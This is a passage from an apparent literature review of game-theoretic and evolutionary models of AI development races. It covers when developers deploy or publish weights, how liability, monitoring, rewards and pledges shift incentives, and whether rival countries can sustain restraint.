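Suppose that deployment costs 10, the system has an 80% chance of being safe, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the winner takes everything. A player prefers leading to following if the system is worth more than 12.5, but expects a gain from leading only if it is worth more than 37.5. If the system is worth 25, the leader expects −10 and the follower −20, so each player would rather lead. If each player instead loses 200 in a catastrophe, the leader expects −30 and the follower −40, so the advantage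 of leading is still 10. Players now prefer to lead at an expected loss whenever the system is worth between 12.5 and 62.5. The greater danger makes deployment worse for both players but no less likely.

Both players would do better to wait for more safety research. If they waited until the system had a 95% chance of being safe, with a catastrophe again counted as −100, the leader would expect 8.75 and the follower −5. Even the follower would then do better than the leader does now. But if either player expected the other to deploy on a certain date, it would gain by deploying just before, so the date keeps getting earlier until leading is no better than following. If the system's value stays at 25, that happens when the system has only a 40% chance of being safe, and both players expect −60.

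The pressure to deploy first can be even stronger when a player believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, leading appears to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 20%. This motive grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the player that most fears AGI may be the most eager to deploy it first.

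The paper proposes two changes to the payoffs. The first is a liability that only the deployer would pay. In the example, a liability of 200, twice each player's loss, would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, the value at which the two players together break even. A developer would have to post the money in advance, and the paper acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin, although a smaller sum would still help. The second change, guaranteeing the loser 40% of the gains, would raise the threshold to the same level.

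Verification has a less certain effect in this model. It can show a leader that its rival is years away, so the leader has time for safety work. But a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

### Why the models disagree

*Strategic Preemption* assumes that a player's rival will accelerate and deploy even if the player holds back, so restraint does not make the player safer. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike avoids a war it would otherwise have started. The harm from catastrophe therefore does not cancel out when the country compares its options, and greater harm makes a first strike less attractive.

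The same cancellation occurs in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two level firms are both racing. If one slows down, the other still pushes the frontier forward, so the hazard stays the same and the slower firm only loses ground. A race can therefore continue even when both firms would prefer to pace. The loss does not cancel out when the rival is pacing, because a firm that races then creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. Nor does it cancel out for a leader, which can hold the frontier back until its rival catches up.

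The models also differ in what happens after one developer moves first. In *Strategic Preemption*, deployment ends the game, and with winner-takes-all payoffs the other player gets nothing, so the threat of a response cannot deter deployment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the race has no finish line, so a firm that breaks away earns somewhat higher profits for a time, and its rival can respond by racing.

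Because of these differences, the models make different predictions about how developers would react to a serious accident that did not end the race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the accident could move developers from racing to pacing if it convinced them that the hazard was higher than they had thought. *Strategic Preemption* predicts that such a warning would fail, because the prize for deploying first would remain.

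In the conclusion of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show how the effect of danger can reverse within a single model. If the danger ends when development stops, a higher hazard shortens the race. Suppose instead that the danger a firm has already created lasts forever, even after development stops. A firm then compares the proportional gain from further progress with

(increase in hazard)/(discount rate + current hazard).

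Suppose the discount rate is 0.1 and one more unit of capability would raise the hazard by 0.05 and profits by 15%. At a current hazard of 0.1, the loss from the added hazard is 0.05/0.2, or 25%, which exceeds the 15% gain, so the firm stops. At a current hazard of 0.4, the loss is only 10%, so the firm continues, because a firm that is already likely to lose everything has less to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger also continues during a pause, but only until safety research catches up, so pausing still has a benefit.

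*Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems to better describe a period in which companies earn money from a series of improving models and can see what their rivals release. *Strategic Preemption* fits a final step that would give one side a decisive and irreversible advantage. The same race could pass through both stages. If developers expected such a step, pacing would probably become harder to sustain beforehand, because the threat that rivals will race later doesn't deter a developer that expects to have won by then.

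### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

Both models leave open whether it is safer for rivals to be close together or far apart. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022, preliminary draft) studies this question in a race between two states. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and may advance by chance in each period. It can deploy the most capable technology it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. The stronger version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is completely safe.

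To win now, a state that is behind must take a large risk by deploying technology it barely understands. If enmity is moderate, or its technology is too weak to offer much chance of winning, it waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because the state now has something worth deploying. If enmity is high and its technology is reasonably effective, it takes the risk while it is still behind. In that case, catching up makes the race safer, because the state can get the same performance from technology it understands better.

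The patent-race result that laggards give up is therefore reassuring only when they are far behind or do not much mind losing. A capable laggard can also lead the leader to deploy early, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. Higher enmity never reduces the risk in this model. The effect of a wider gap depends on other conditions, so Stafford and colleagues caution against general advice to help the leader or the laggard. They suggest reducing enmity may work better.

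In the model, safety research can also increase the risk. In one example with low enmity, the most capable version available to a state has a 21% chance of causing a disaster each time it is used, and neither state will use it. Both wait while one is ahead, and if they draw level they deploy only the safer version. If research cuts the chance to 16%, both states use the most capable version throughout the race, and the overall risk rises. Further improvements then reduce the risk, because there is no riskier version for the states to switch to. With higher enmity, states are already willing to take large risks, so a safety improvement is more likely to help.

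These figures describe the safest equilibrium. Other equilibria can be more dangerous, particularly when each state would hold back only if it expected the other to do so.

### Results that depend on having two players

The number of rivals mattered in the one-shot models, but most models of races over time have only two. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves its cutoffs for two firms, with a leader that waits for a single follower. This account would need changing if there were several followers at different distances, because the leader would have to wait longer for the last of them, and any of them could restart the danger by pushing the frontier above the threshold.

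The cancellation in *Strategic Preemption* should hold for any number of players, but the proposed liability would have to grow with that number. With ten players, deployment would put ten times the individual loss at stake, so the deployer would have to face a liability of ten times that loss, instead of twice as with two players. Stafford and colleagues report that their main findings hold with more than two states. In their three-state examples, having one leader and two laggards is safest when enmity is low, and a three-way tie is safest when enmity and the laggards' capabilities are both high. Between these cases, the safest arrangement can be two leaders and one laggard.

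*Racing to Ruin* extends its limit on how far firms advance to any number of firms, provided each can see immediately when another stops. The first firm to stop knows that the others will see it and stop in turn until only one is left, and that firm also prefers to stop. This requires every firm to be willing to stop, which is a stronger assumption in a larger group. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being willing, a firm can be 90% confident that the race will end when it has one rival, but only 39% confident when it has nine.

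## Evolutionary models: which strategies spread among many developers

In the models described so far, each developer works out its best reply to what it expects the others to do. Evolutionary game theory makes the weaker assumption that developers copy strategies that have worked well for others. A successful strategy becomes more common, which may change how well it works. The aim is to find out which behaviour takes over in a large population. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues point out in *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) that players in such models don't need to be fully rational or have complete information.

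### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) introduced the race model that most later work extends. Two developers from a large population race to complete W development steps. The first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they finish together. During the race, they share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays a cost c each round and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances s steps (s > 1), but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned.

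If nobody monitors the developers, their average payoffs per round are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | B/2W + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| Unsafe developer | (1 − p)[sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p)[sB/2W + b/2] |

In the main example, b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, B = 10,000 and W = 100. Two safe developers each get 50 a round from the prize and 1 from the market after paying for safety. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time, so it gets 152.4 a round if it avoids disaster, while the safe developer gets 0.6. The risk of disaster determines which type of game they are playing.

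| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 121.9 | 0.6 | 61.6 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 51 | 61.0 | 0.6 | 30.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 51 | 45.7 | 0.6 | 23.1 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 51 | 15.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 | Stag hunt |

### When each strategy spreads

At each step, one developer compares its average payoff with that of another, chosen at random. If the other earns d more, the first copies its strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βd)), where β measures how strongly developers respond to payoffs. At β = 0.1, a developer has a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 10 more and a 27% chance of copying one that earns 10 less. Occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random, so a strategy that has died out can return.

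At risks of 20% and 60%, unsafe developers earn more than safe ones whatever the rest of the population does, so unsafe play spreads. At 70% and 90%, the game is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on how many developers are already safe. Safe developers earn more only if the safe share of the population exceeds a tipping point, which is 81% at a 70% risk and 17% at a 90% risk. Random experiments and copying errors occasionally carry the population across the tipping point, more easily when the current share is close to it. Over a long period, the population therefore spends most of its time safe if the tipping point is below one half, and unsafe if it is above.

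When the prize is much larger than the market income, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p is above 1 − 1/s, and safe play tends to spread if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe play spreads and leaves developers better off. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe play still spreads, although developers would all earn more if they were safe. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and think a short race needs regulation only there.

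The claim that unsafe play is beneficial when the risk of disaster is below 33% is based only on the developers' earnings. It also measures them per round, as if a developer that finished early could immediately start something equally lucrative. Over the whole race, two unsafe developers earn about 5,133 each if they escape disaster, while two safe ones earn 5,100 each. Even a 1% risk of disaster would outweigh that gain. If developers compared their total earnings, which seems a better description of a race that happens only once, the dilemma zone would run from under 1% to about 66%.

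Conditional strategies help little in a short race. A developer that starts safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind in the first round and never catches up, so it still misses the prize.

The results depend on how the race ends. In the evolutionary model in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, the race ends after a random round, and whoever is ahead wins. If developers can only be always safe or always unsafe, both strategies are stable when the risk of disaster is between about 52% and 92%. But if developers can respond to each other, being always safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can be unsafe once, copy its safe opponent from then on, and win by half a step with almost no risk. At a 90% risk, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, this keeps a developer half a step behind,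 which protects it because only winners can suffer a disaster. The model predicts almost entirely unsafe play at a 60% risk and, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), only 1.9% unsafe play at a 90% risk.

### Why a long race can need different rules

If W is a million instead of 100, the prize adds only about 0.01 a round, and developers compete mainly for the market. Monitoring then matters more than speed. Suppose a regulator has a 50% chance of catching an unsafe developer in each round. A developer that is caught earns nothing that round, and its rival, if not caught, takes the whole market.

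At a 20% risk of disaster, two safe developers each get about 1 per round, and two unsafe developers each get 1.2. But when a safe developer faces an unsafe one, the safe developer gets 1.8, because its rival is often off the market, and the unsafe developer gets only about 0.96. Safe play is now dominant, so it spreads even though all developers would earn more if they were all unsafe. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which safe play takes the place of defection. If the regulator stopped monitoring, unsafe play would spread and each developer would get 1.6.

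Strict enforcement would help developers in the dilemma zone of a short race, but it would therefore reduce their earnings in this long one. At a 60% risk, the same enforcement would not reduce their earnings, because two safe developers then earn more than two unsafe ones even without monitoring. A regulator would need to know both the length of the race and the risk, but is unlikely to know either early on.

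The argument for relaxing the rules again leaves out everyone except the developers. In the example, relaxing them gains each developer 0.6 a round. If each disaster also harmed outsiders by the equivalent of 3 a round, the expected harm would cancel that gain. In an extension, Han and colleagues let a disaster take some or all of a safe rival's earnings too. This hardly affects a short race, where the safe loser has little to lose. In a long race, it makes unsafe play more common, because safe play no longer protects a developer from its rival's disaster.

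### More teams and unequal developers

With N teams in each race, the upper boundary of the dilemma zone in a short race becomes

1 − 1/(N × H × s), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N.

At s = 1.5, the upper boundary is 78% for two teams, 88% for three and 94% for five, while the lower boundary stays at 33%. The upper boundary rises because a single unsafe team takes the whole prize from any number of safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team. This result agrees with Armstrong's finding that extra rivals add danger, and differs from Polborn's.

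In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) also find that cooperation is easier in small groups, especially when developers give up little by cooperating and think the risk of failure is high. This independent support is useful because Han is an author of nearly all the other evolutionary studies discussed here, and most of those use the same basic race model.

In the models so far, every developer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks, where each competes with and copies only its neighbours. A grid in which everyone has four neighbours changes the results very little. In a *scale-free* network, where a few hubs have many links and most developers have few, unsafe play becomes much less common in the dilemma zone of a short race,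 although it doesn't disappear.

Hubs, the developers with the most connections, are influential because their payoffs add up over many races, so their neighbours see them as successful and copy them. Making hubs always play safe therefore leads many others to play safe too. When the race was long, doing this to only the largest hub in a population of a thousand was usually enough to make everyone safe. Developers benefited from this when the risk was 30%, but at 10% they would have had higher payoffs from playing unsafe.

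When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results were close to those for the grid. The advantage of an unequal industry therefore depends on whether firms copy the largest total profits or the best return per market. Nobody has mapped the network of AI developers well enough to tell which version of the model fits, so a regulator can't safely assume that it can concentrate on a few dominant firms.

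### Punishments, rewards and pledges

Developers may also try to influence each other. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), a safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it or refusing to collaborate, but this slows the punisher too. Punishment can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival. If it stops both, the unsafe developer cannot reach the prize, and selection favours safe play throughout the dilemma zone. When risk is low, however, punishment that greatly slows the rival but only slightly slows the punisher suppresses unsafe play that would have benefited the developers.

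A developer can instead reward a safe rival by speeding it up. If the reward adds 3 to the rival's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's, developers that give rewards tend to replace unsafe ones when the risk is above 44%, whereas ordinary safe developers tend to do so only above 78%. Developers that give rewards remain rare, because a safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any does better, but they help the population move from unsafe to safe play. Rewards don't suppress beneficial risk-taking when the risk is low, so Han and colleagues favour them when the risk is unknown and favour punishment when it is clearly high.

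Voluntary commitments partly remove the need to know the risk. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), two developers can agree before they race to act safely, and only a developer that breaks the agreement faces punishment. At intermediate risks, the most successful developers keep the agreement, punish a partner that breaks it, and develop unsafely if the other developer refuses to commit, so refusing brings no advantage over them. At low risks, developers that openly refuse to commit come to dominate, which is the more profitable outcome for the population. The results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

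If punishment is weak, some developers promise to be safe and then cheat. The study covers only short races between two developers, so it doesn't show whether four developers would keep a safety pledge if a fifth refused to join. The four would have to either abandon safety whenever they raced the fifth or let it win.

Regulators have their own incentives. In the basic model in *Trust AI Regulation?*, users, developers and regulators all copy successful members of their own group. Regulators that neglect enforcement save money and receive the same funding as those that enforce, so neglect spreads however severe the penalties for developers are. Enforcement can survive if regulating is not too expensive and users refuse to trust AI whose regulator has a bad reputation.

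Paying regulators for each violation they find is less reliable. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, warn that companies would adjust their behaviour to how closely private regulators were looking, which would discourage those regulators from developing better tests. Users can also check developers. In *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026), AI becomes safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the extra cost of safety and users can afford to do so at least occasionally.

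### Whether safe and unsafe developers coexist

In the basic short race, any mixture of safe and unsafe developers is temporary. Either one strategy always does better, or there is a tipping point and the population moves towards all safe or all unsafe depending on which side of it it starts. Many published frequencies are therefore easy to misread as shares of developers. The usual calculation assumes that developers try new strategies so rarely that at most two strategies are present at once, and that one normally takes over before the next appears. A result of 60% unsafe then means that the whole population is unsafe 60% of the time.

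A stable mixture requires each strategy to do better when it is rare, as in the game of chicken. This can happen in a long race with monitoring. In the earlier example, with a 50% chance of detection but only a 10% risk of disaster, always-safe and always-unsafe developers earn the same when about 85% of the population is safe. If more developers were safe, an unsafe one could profit from its speed, and if fewer were safe, a safe developer would gain more customers from rivals that had been caught.

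Populations can also cycle between strategies. When developers can punish each other, unsafe developers spread among safe ones that don't punish, punishers then replace the unsafe developers, and developers stop punishing once no unsafe ones remain. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, a similar cycle between enforcement and unsafe development can arise if governments reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, because enforcement is then worthwhile for regulators only while there are enough unsafe developers to catch. Frequent experimentation also keeps several strategies present, although some survive only because developers keep trying them.

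### Imitation among a few deliberate players

Imitation reasonably describes how testing routines or release practices spread through a large industry, but it fits the frontier less well. The simulations typically use between 100 and about 1,000 developers, who can observe the results of many races before changing their behaviour. A handful of companies or governments competing for a decisive advantage might see only one race finish, and the losers could not use what they had learned.

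Real developers also see their rivals' actual results, which may be very different from the average payoffs compared in the models. At a 90% risk of disaster, safe play should usually spread. But one in ten unsafe developers would escape disaster, and a survivor facing a safe rival would earn three times as much per round as two safe developers earn when racing each other. If other firms copied the most profitable company they saw, unsafe play might spread at risks where the model predicts safety.

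The copying rule may matter less, since Bashir and colleagues obtained broadly similar results when users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. A larger limitation is that existing models concentrate on winner-takes-all competition. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this focus in their review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, although open and proprietary systems may coexist by serving different markets.

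Developers who only imitate also cannot plan. The leader in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives up its head start because it expects its rival to pace after catching up. An imitator would give up its lead only after seeing another developer benefit from doing so.

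## Models of release: when to deploy and whether to publish the weights

Most of the models so far treat building a system and releasing it as one decision, or assume a fixed lag between the two. In practice, a developer with a finished system still has to choose when and to whom to release it, and whether to publish its weights, the parameters that let anyone run or change it.

Release decisions can make deployment much less centralised than development. Few organisations can afford to train a frontier model, but anyone with suitable hardware can run one whose weights are public. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. Deployment can also be more centralised than development, as when one regulator decides what several developers may sell.

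A developer that sells access to a model over a network can refuse customers, fix flaws or withdraw the model, but it has no such control over copies of weights it has already published.

### Releasing early or testing first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release AI products. Two firms each have a product and two periods in which to sell it. Each product is unsafe with probability λ. A firm that releases in the first period learns for certain whether its product is safe, because an unsafe product causes a disaster immediately. If that happens, the firm withdraws the product and pays a liability L, which may cover only part of the harm. A firm that waits can test its product privately. The test never flags a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one.

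A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. Two firms that release together each serve half the market, which halves both the profit from a safe product and the liability for an unsafe one. If one firm releases first and its product proves safe, it keeps a share k > 1/2 of the market when the other arrives. The two products' risks have correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the risks are independent, and at ρ = 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues think correlation is likely because so many AI products derive from a few underlying models.

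Suppose that the test is perfect and both periods count equally. The firms then learn nothing from an early release that they could not learn by testing. If the expected profit from the first period,

E = (1 − λ) − λL,

is negative, they earn most between them by waiting. But a firm that releases early also increases its later market share by k − 1/2, which matters only if both products turn out to be safe. This advantage is worth

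A = (k − 1/2) × [(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ)],

where the expression in square brackets is the probability that both are safe. Releasing early changes a firm's payoff by E + A if its rival waits, and by E/2 + A if its rival also releases, because the two then share the expected loss.

### Similar products and the fear of missing out

As an example, let a safe product earn 100 a period, let the liability also be 100, and let each product have a 55% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases first keeps 80% of the market. Early release then has an expected first-period loss of 10, and the firms' total payoffs are:

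| Correlation of risks | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while rival releases | Both release | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 29.9 | Stag hunt |
| 1 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 | 17.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With independent risks, both products are safe only about 20% of the time, so the first-mover advantage is worth about 6, which outweighs a loss of 5 but not a loss of 10. The game is therefore a stag hunt. Both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they wait, but fear of missing out can keep them in the one where both release early.

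With perfectly correlated risks, both products are safe 45% of the time and the advantage is worth 13.5, so releasing early is each firm's best choice whatever its rival does. This becomes true at a correlation of about 0.53. Similar technology makes premature release more likely because if one firm's product is safe, its rival's probably is too. The firms would then share the market, which makes releasing first matter more.

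Better testing does not reliably solve the problem. In the perfectly correlated case, if tests catch fewer than about 90% of unsafe products, the firms jointly do best by releasing early, because the market reveals what the tests would miss. More accurate tests make waiting the better joint choice, but both firms still release early.

### Waiting for a rival to go first

When tests are imperfect and risks are similar, a firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. Suppose the risks are perfectly correlated, tests catch 70% of unsafe products, a first mover keeps 60% of the market, and profits and liability are as before.

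| Chance that the products are unsafe | Both wait | Release alone | Wait while rival releases | Both release | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10.7 | 24.8 | 19.2 | 22.0 | Both release |
| 57% | 7.0 | 11.8 | 17.2 | 14.5 | One releases, one waits |
| 62% | 3.2 | −1.2 | 15.2 | 7.0 | Both wait |

At a 57% risk, a firm should release if its rival waits and wait if its rival releases. As in the game of chicken, the firms end up doing opposite things, but here the one that waits does better because it enters the market only after its rival's product has proved safe.

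At 62%, neither firm is willing to release first. A single early release would raise the firms' joint profit from 6.4 to 14, but the firm that released would lose 1.2 while the other gained 15.2. Choi and colleagues call this *insufficient entry*, but it is insufficient only for the firms' joint profit. If a disaster would do far more harm than the firms pay for, and later harms count about as much as earlier ones, society is better off when both firms wait.

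### Three regimes and the role of liability

How competition distorts release depends on the risk. Suppose again that the liability equals one period's profit, both periods count equally and a first mover keeps 80% of the market. Below a 50% risk, early release is profitable on its own, and both firms release early. Between 50% and about 62%, competition can cause premature release. Between 62% and 73%, it can cause too little early release. Above 73%, both firms wait, which is also best for them jointly.

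Each distortion occurs only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. These boundaries assume that when two equilibria exist, the firms reach the one they both prefer. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can cause premature release in part of the middle range too.

These examples assume low liability, which is why their risks are implausibly high for a product that a firm would consider selling. If a disaster cost the firm nine times its profit for a period, a firm that released early would expect a loss in the first period at any risk above 10%.

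A firm's incentives differ from society's because it neither pays for all the harm nor receives all the benefit. For a firm without competitors, Choi and colleagues find that the two match if

L = D/(1 + C),

where D is the total harm from a disaster and C is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the firm's profit. If consumers gain twice as much as the firm, a disaster that does 30 of harm calls for a liability of 10. With two firms, the same rule makes their joint interest match society's, but each may still release early to get ahead of the other.

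Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest making AI systems less alike and reducing first-mover advantages, for instance through public support for open-weight models. These aims may conflict, because many products built on the same open-weight model would share its flaws. If governments cannot change these conditions enough, Choi and colleagues support regulating releases directly according to their risk.

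### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also release a model to some users before others. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory that decides how long to restrict a new model to people who defend software. Defenders and attackers then race to patch or exploit newly discovered flaws. A defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit.

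Because of this difference, giving both sides a better AI model at the same time does little for the defenders. In the game, as both sides move from GPT-4o to Anthropic's much more capable Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and the defenders' losses hardly change. Withholding the new model from everyone also leaves the two sides level. Defenders benefit from getting the model first. For Mythos Preview, the laboratory's best policy is to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic ran such a programme, Project Glasswing, for selected partners.

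The 24-week figure is only illustrative. Landolt and colleagues obtained the success rates for attack and defence from a panel of language models playing security experts, and they chose the penalty for delay themselves. With one software flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The model also has only one laboratory, so no competitor can end the defenders' advantage by releasing a comparable system.

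### Why laggards publish and leaders stay closed

Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model the choice to publish a model in a race where each developer cares only about how far it is ahead of or behind its best rival. Publishing improves the developer's own position because outsiders fix bugs, extend the model and become more interested in working for the developer. It also improves rivals' positions because they can study the model and build on it. A developer publishes if doing so improves its own position more than it improves that of the best rival, which may be a different developer after publication.

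Suppose A is at 10, B at 8 and C at 6. If A published its model, A would gain 1, B would gain 0.5 because it already knows most of what A would reveal, and C would gain 4. A would move to 11 and C to 10, which would cut A's lead over its nearest rival from 2 to 1, so A doesn't publish. If C published instead, it would also gain 1, but A might gain only 0.2 from the weaker model. C's gap to A would shrink from 4 to 3.2, so C publishes.

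In a second version of the model, developers can publish partially. A then does best by publishing about 57% of what it could. Up to that point, B is A's nearest rival, and A gains more from publishing than B does. Beyond it, C overtakes B and gains more than A from any further publication. This might explain why a leader would publish smaller or older models while keeping its best one closed.

The result is a closed leader with open followers. It depends on the assumption that a laggard's work is of little use to the leaders, which Mladenovic and colleagues consider reasonable but do not derive. A laggard with an important new technique would have good reason to keep it secret. The payoffs also do not count shared progress. With two developers, one's lead is the other's deficit, so publication can never make both better off.

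The assumption about outside help may also be too optimistic. An interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026) reported hardly any collaboration between large companies, even on open models. If most contributions come from smaller users, the gain from publishing the weights could be modest, and fewer developers would do it.

### Openness as a business decision

The decision to publish also depends on a developer's other products. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes a firm that can sell access to its model now or publish it and let outsiders improve it, which makes the firm's own applications more profitable later. A firm with few applications prefers the immediate revenue, and one that owns most of the applications has little need for outside help, so firms between these extremes are the most likely to publish. A large lead in quality again favours staying closed, and Habibi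 finds the same relationship in data on major releases. The pattern of closed leaders is more credible because it appears in two models with such different payoffs.

Xu and colleagues add a customer that adapts the developer's model for its own users and may later switch to a competitor. Openness makes the model easier to adapt, which brings in more business now. But it also makes a competitor's model easier to adopt, because the customer can reuse published tools and information. The customer's experience with the original model has the opposite effect, making it easier to stay.

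As that experience becomes more valuable, openness can fall and then rise. In one of the paper's numerical examples, if experience saves the customer little, the developer publishes as much as it can, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave. Once experience is valuable enough to make the customer worth keeping, the developer cuts openness to about 21% of the maximum. As experience becomes more valuable still, openness rises gradually to 28%, then jumps to 76% when the developer also lowers its fee to encourage use. A developer can therefore keep customers with either a closed model or a fairly open one.

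A law requiring full openness could backfire here. The developer could no longer keep the customer, so it would have no reason to charge a low fee at the start. The higher fee can reduce use enough to outweigh the benefits of openness, though this problem can disappear if customers can carry their experience over to another model. A law can also allow for degrees of openness. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) examines developers that choose how open to be in response to their competitors, including developers whose models fall short of the threshold for open source.

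### Mixed patterns of release and the harms left out

Together, these models suggest a market between full centralisation and full openness. A few leaders sell access to the most capable systems, perhaps after restricting it for a period, while followers publish the weights of somewhat weaker ones. Among firms with similar products, one may release first while another waits to see what happens. None of the models produces this whole pattern, because none lets developers choose both timing and openness while facing a risk of disaster.

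One developer's release decision could undermine another's. If a leader plans to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access but a follower publishes a comparable model after 12 weeks, attackers get the same capability halfway through that period. The follower in Mladenovic and colleagues' model would not take this into account. It publishes if it gains 1 and its best rival gains 0.2, however large the expected harm to the public.

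The models of openness by Habibi and by Xu and colleagues also concern profits and growth rather than catastrophe. They omit two dangers that critics of open weights have raised, both noted in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025): users can remove a model's safeguards, and its developer may be unable to fix its flaws centrally.

Choi and colleagues include disasters in their model but assume that withdrawing an unsafe product stops the harm. A firm benefits from what it learns by releasing early only because it can then withdraw the product. That benefit largely disappears when a firm publishes weights, so the case for testing first is stronger for publishing weights than for selling access. Waiting to learn from a rival's release also works only if the danger becomes apparent quickly and the disaster is small enough for the waiting firm to survive.

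## Two-country games of racing, pausing and sabotage

Governments can fund, restrain or take over the firms in the release models, so in another group of studies the players are countries, usually the United States and China. These studies examine whether either country would gain by holding back its whole AI industry. Countries also have options that firms mostly lack, such as sabotaging a foreign project.

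### Baseline or accelerated development

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by moving resources away from reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country exposes both to an expected harm of c from loss of control, misuse or a great-power war.

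Whatever its rival does, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first by 0.5 − x, which is worth

(0.5 − x)(A − B).

If the rival is already accelerating, the country bears c either way, so it should accelerate too. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating creates a new danger, and the country gains only if the expression above is larger than c. If it is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

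With A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the improved chance of being first is worth 12.

| Cost of acceleration (c) | Both baseline | Accelerate alone | Baseline alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 74 | 50 | 62 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 | Stag hunt |

At c = 20, a country does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% (12/20) likely to do the same. Either doubling the danger or halving the first-mover advantage would lower that threshold to 30%.

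Joint restraint is worth exactly c more to each country than joint acceleration. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which analyses a similar game between a leader and a follower, notes that this gain limits how much a country will give up for verification. In the example, each country would accept inspections that lower its payoff by up to 20 in the stag hunt, but by only up to 8 in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone cannot work.

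### Restraint while AGI is still distant

In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose their pace in every round until AGI arrives. As in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a grim trigger (permanent racing after any breach) can sustain restraint. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. If a country's pace makes no difference to its income in the meantime, restraint lasts as long as

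c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B).

This condition is much easier to meet than the one-shot version. A country that breaks away gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds, but it starts a race in which it will eventually lose c. If c = 8 and the chance of AGI is 10% per round, the country gains 1.2 and loses 8 by breaking away. At that value of c, restraint fails only when the chance of AGI per round exceeds two thirds.

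A round is in effect the time a rival takes to notice a violation and respond. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the countries can sustain restraint with a delay of up to about 21 months. If the chance is 20%, the delay must be less than five months.

Sytsma and Moon reach a similar conclusion in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), where states can comply, race openly or cheat in secret. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but a state that mainly wants to be first will be deterred only if it expects its rival to catch it. As AGI approaches, less time remains to punish cheating. Only measures that affect a state's position after AGI would then still work, perhaps by tying its share of the benefits to its earlier conduct.

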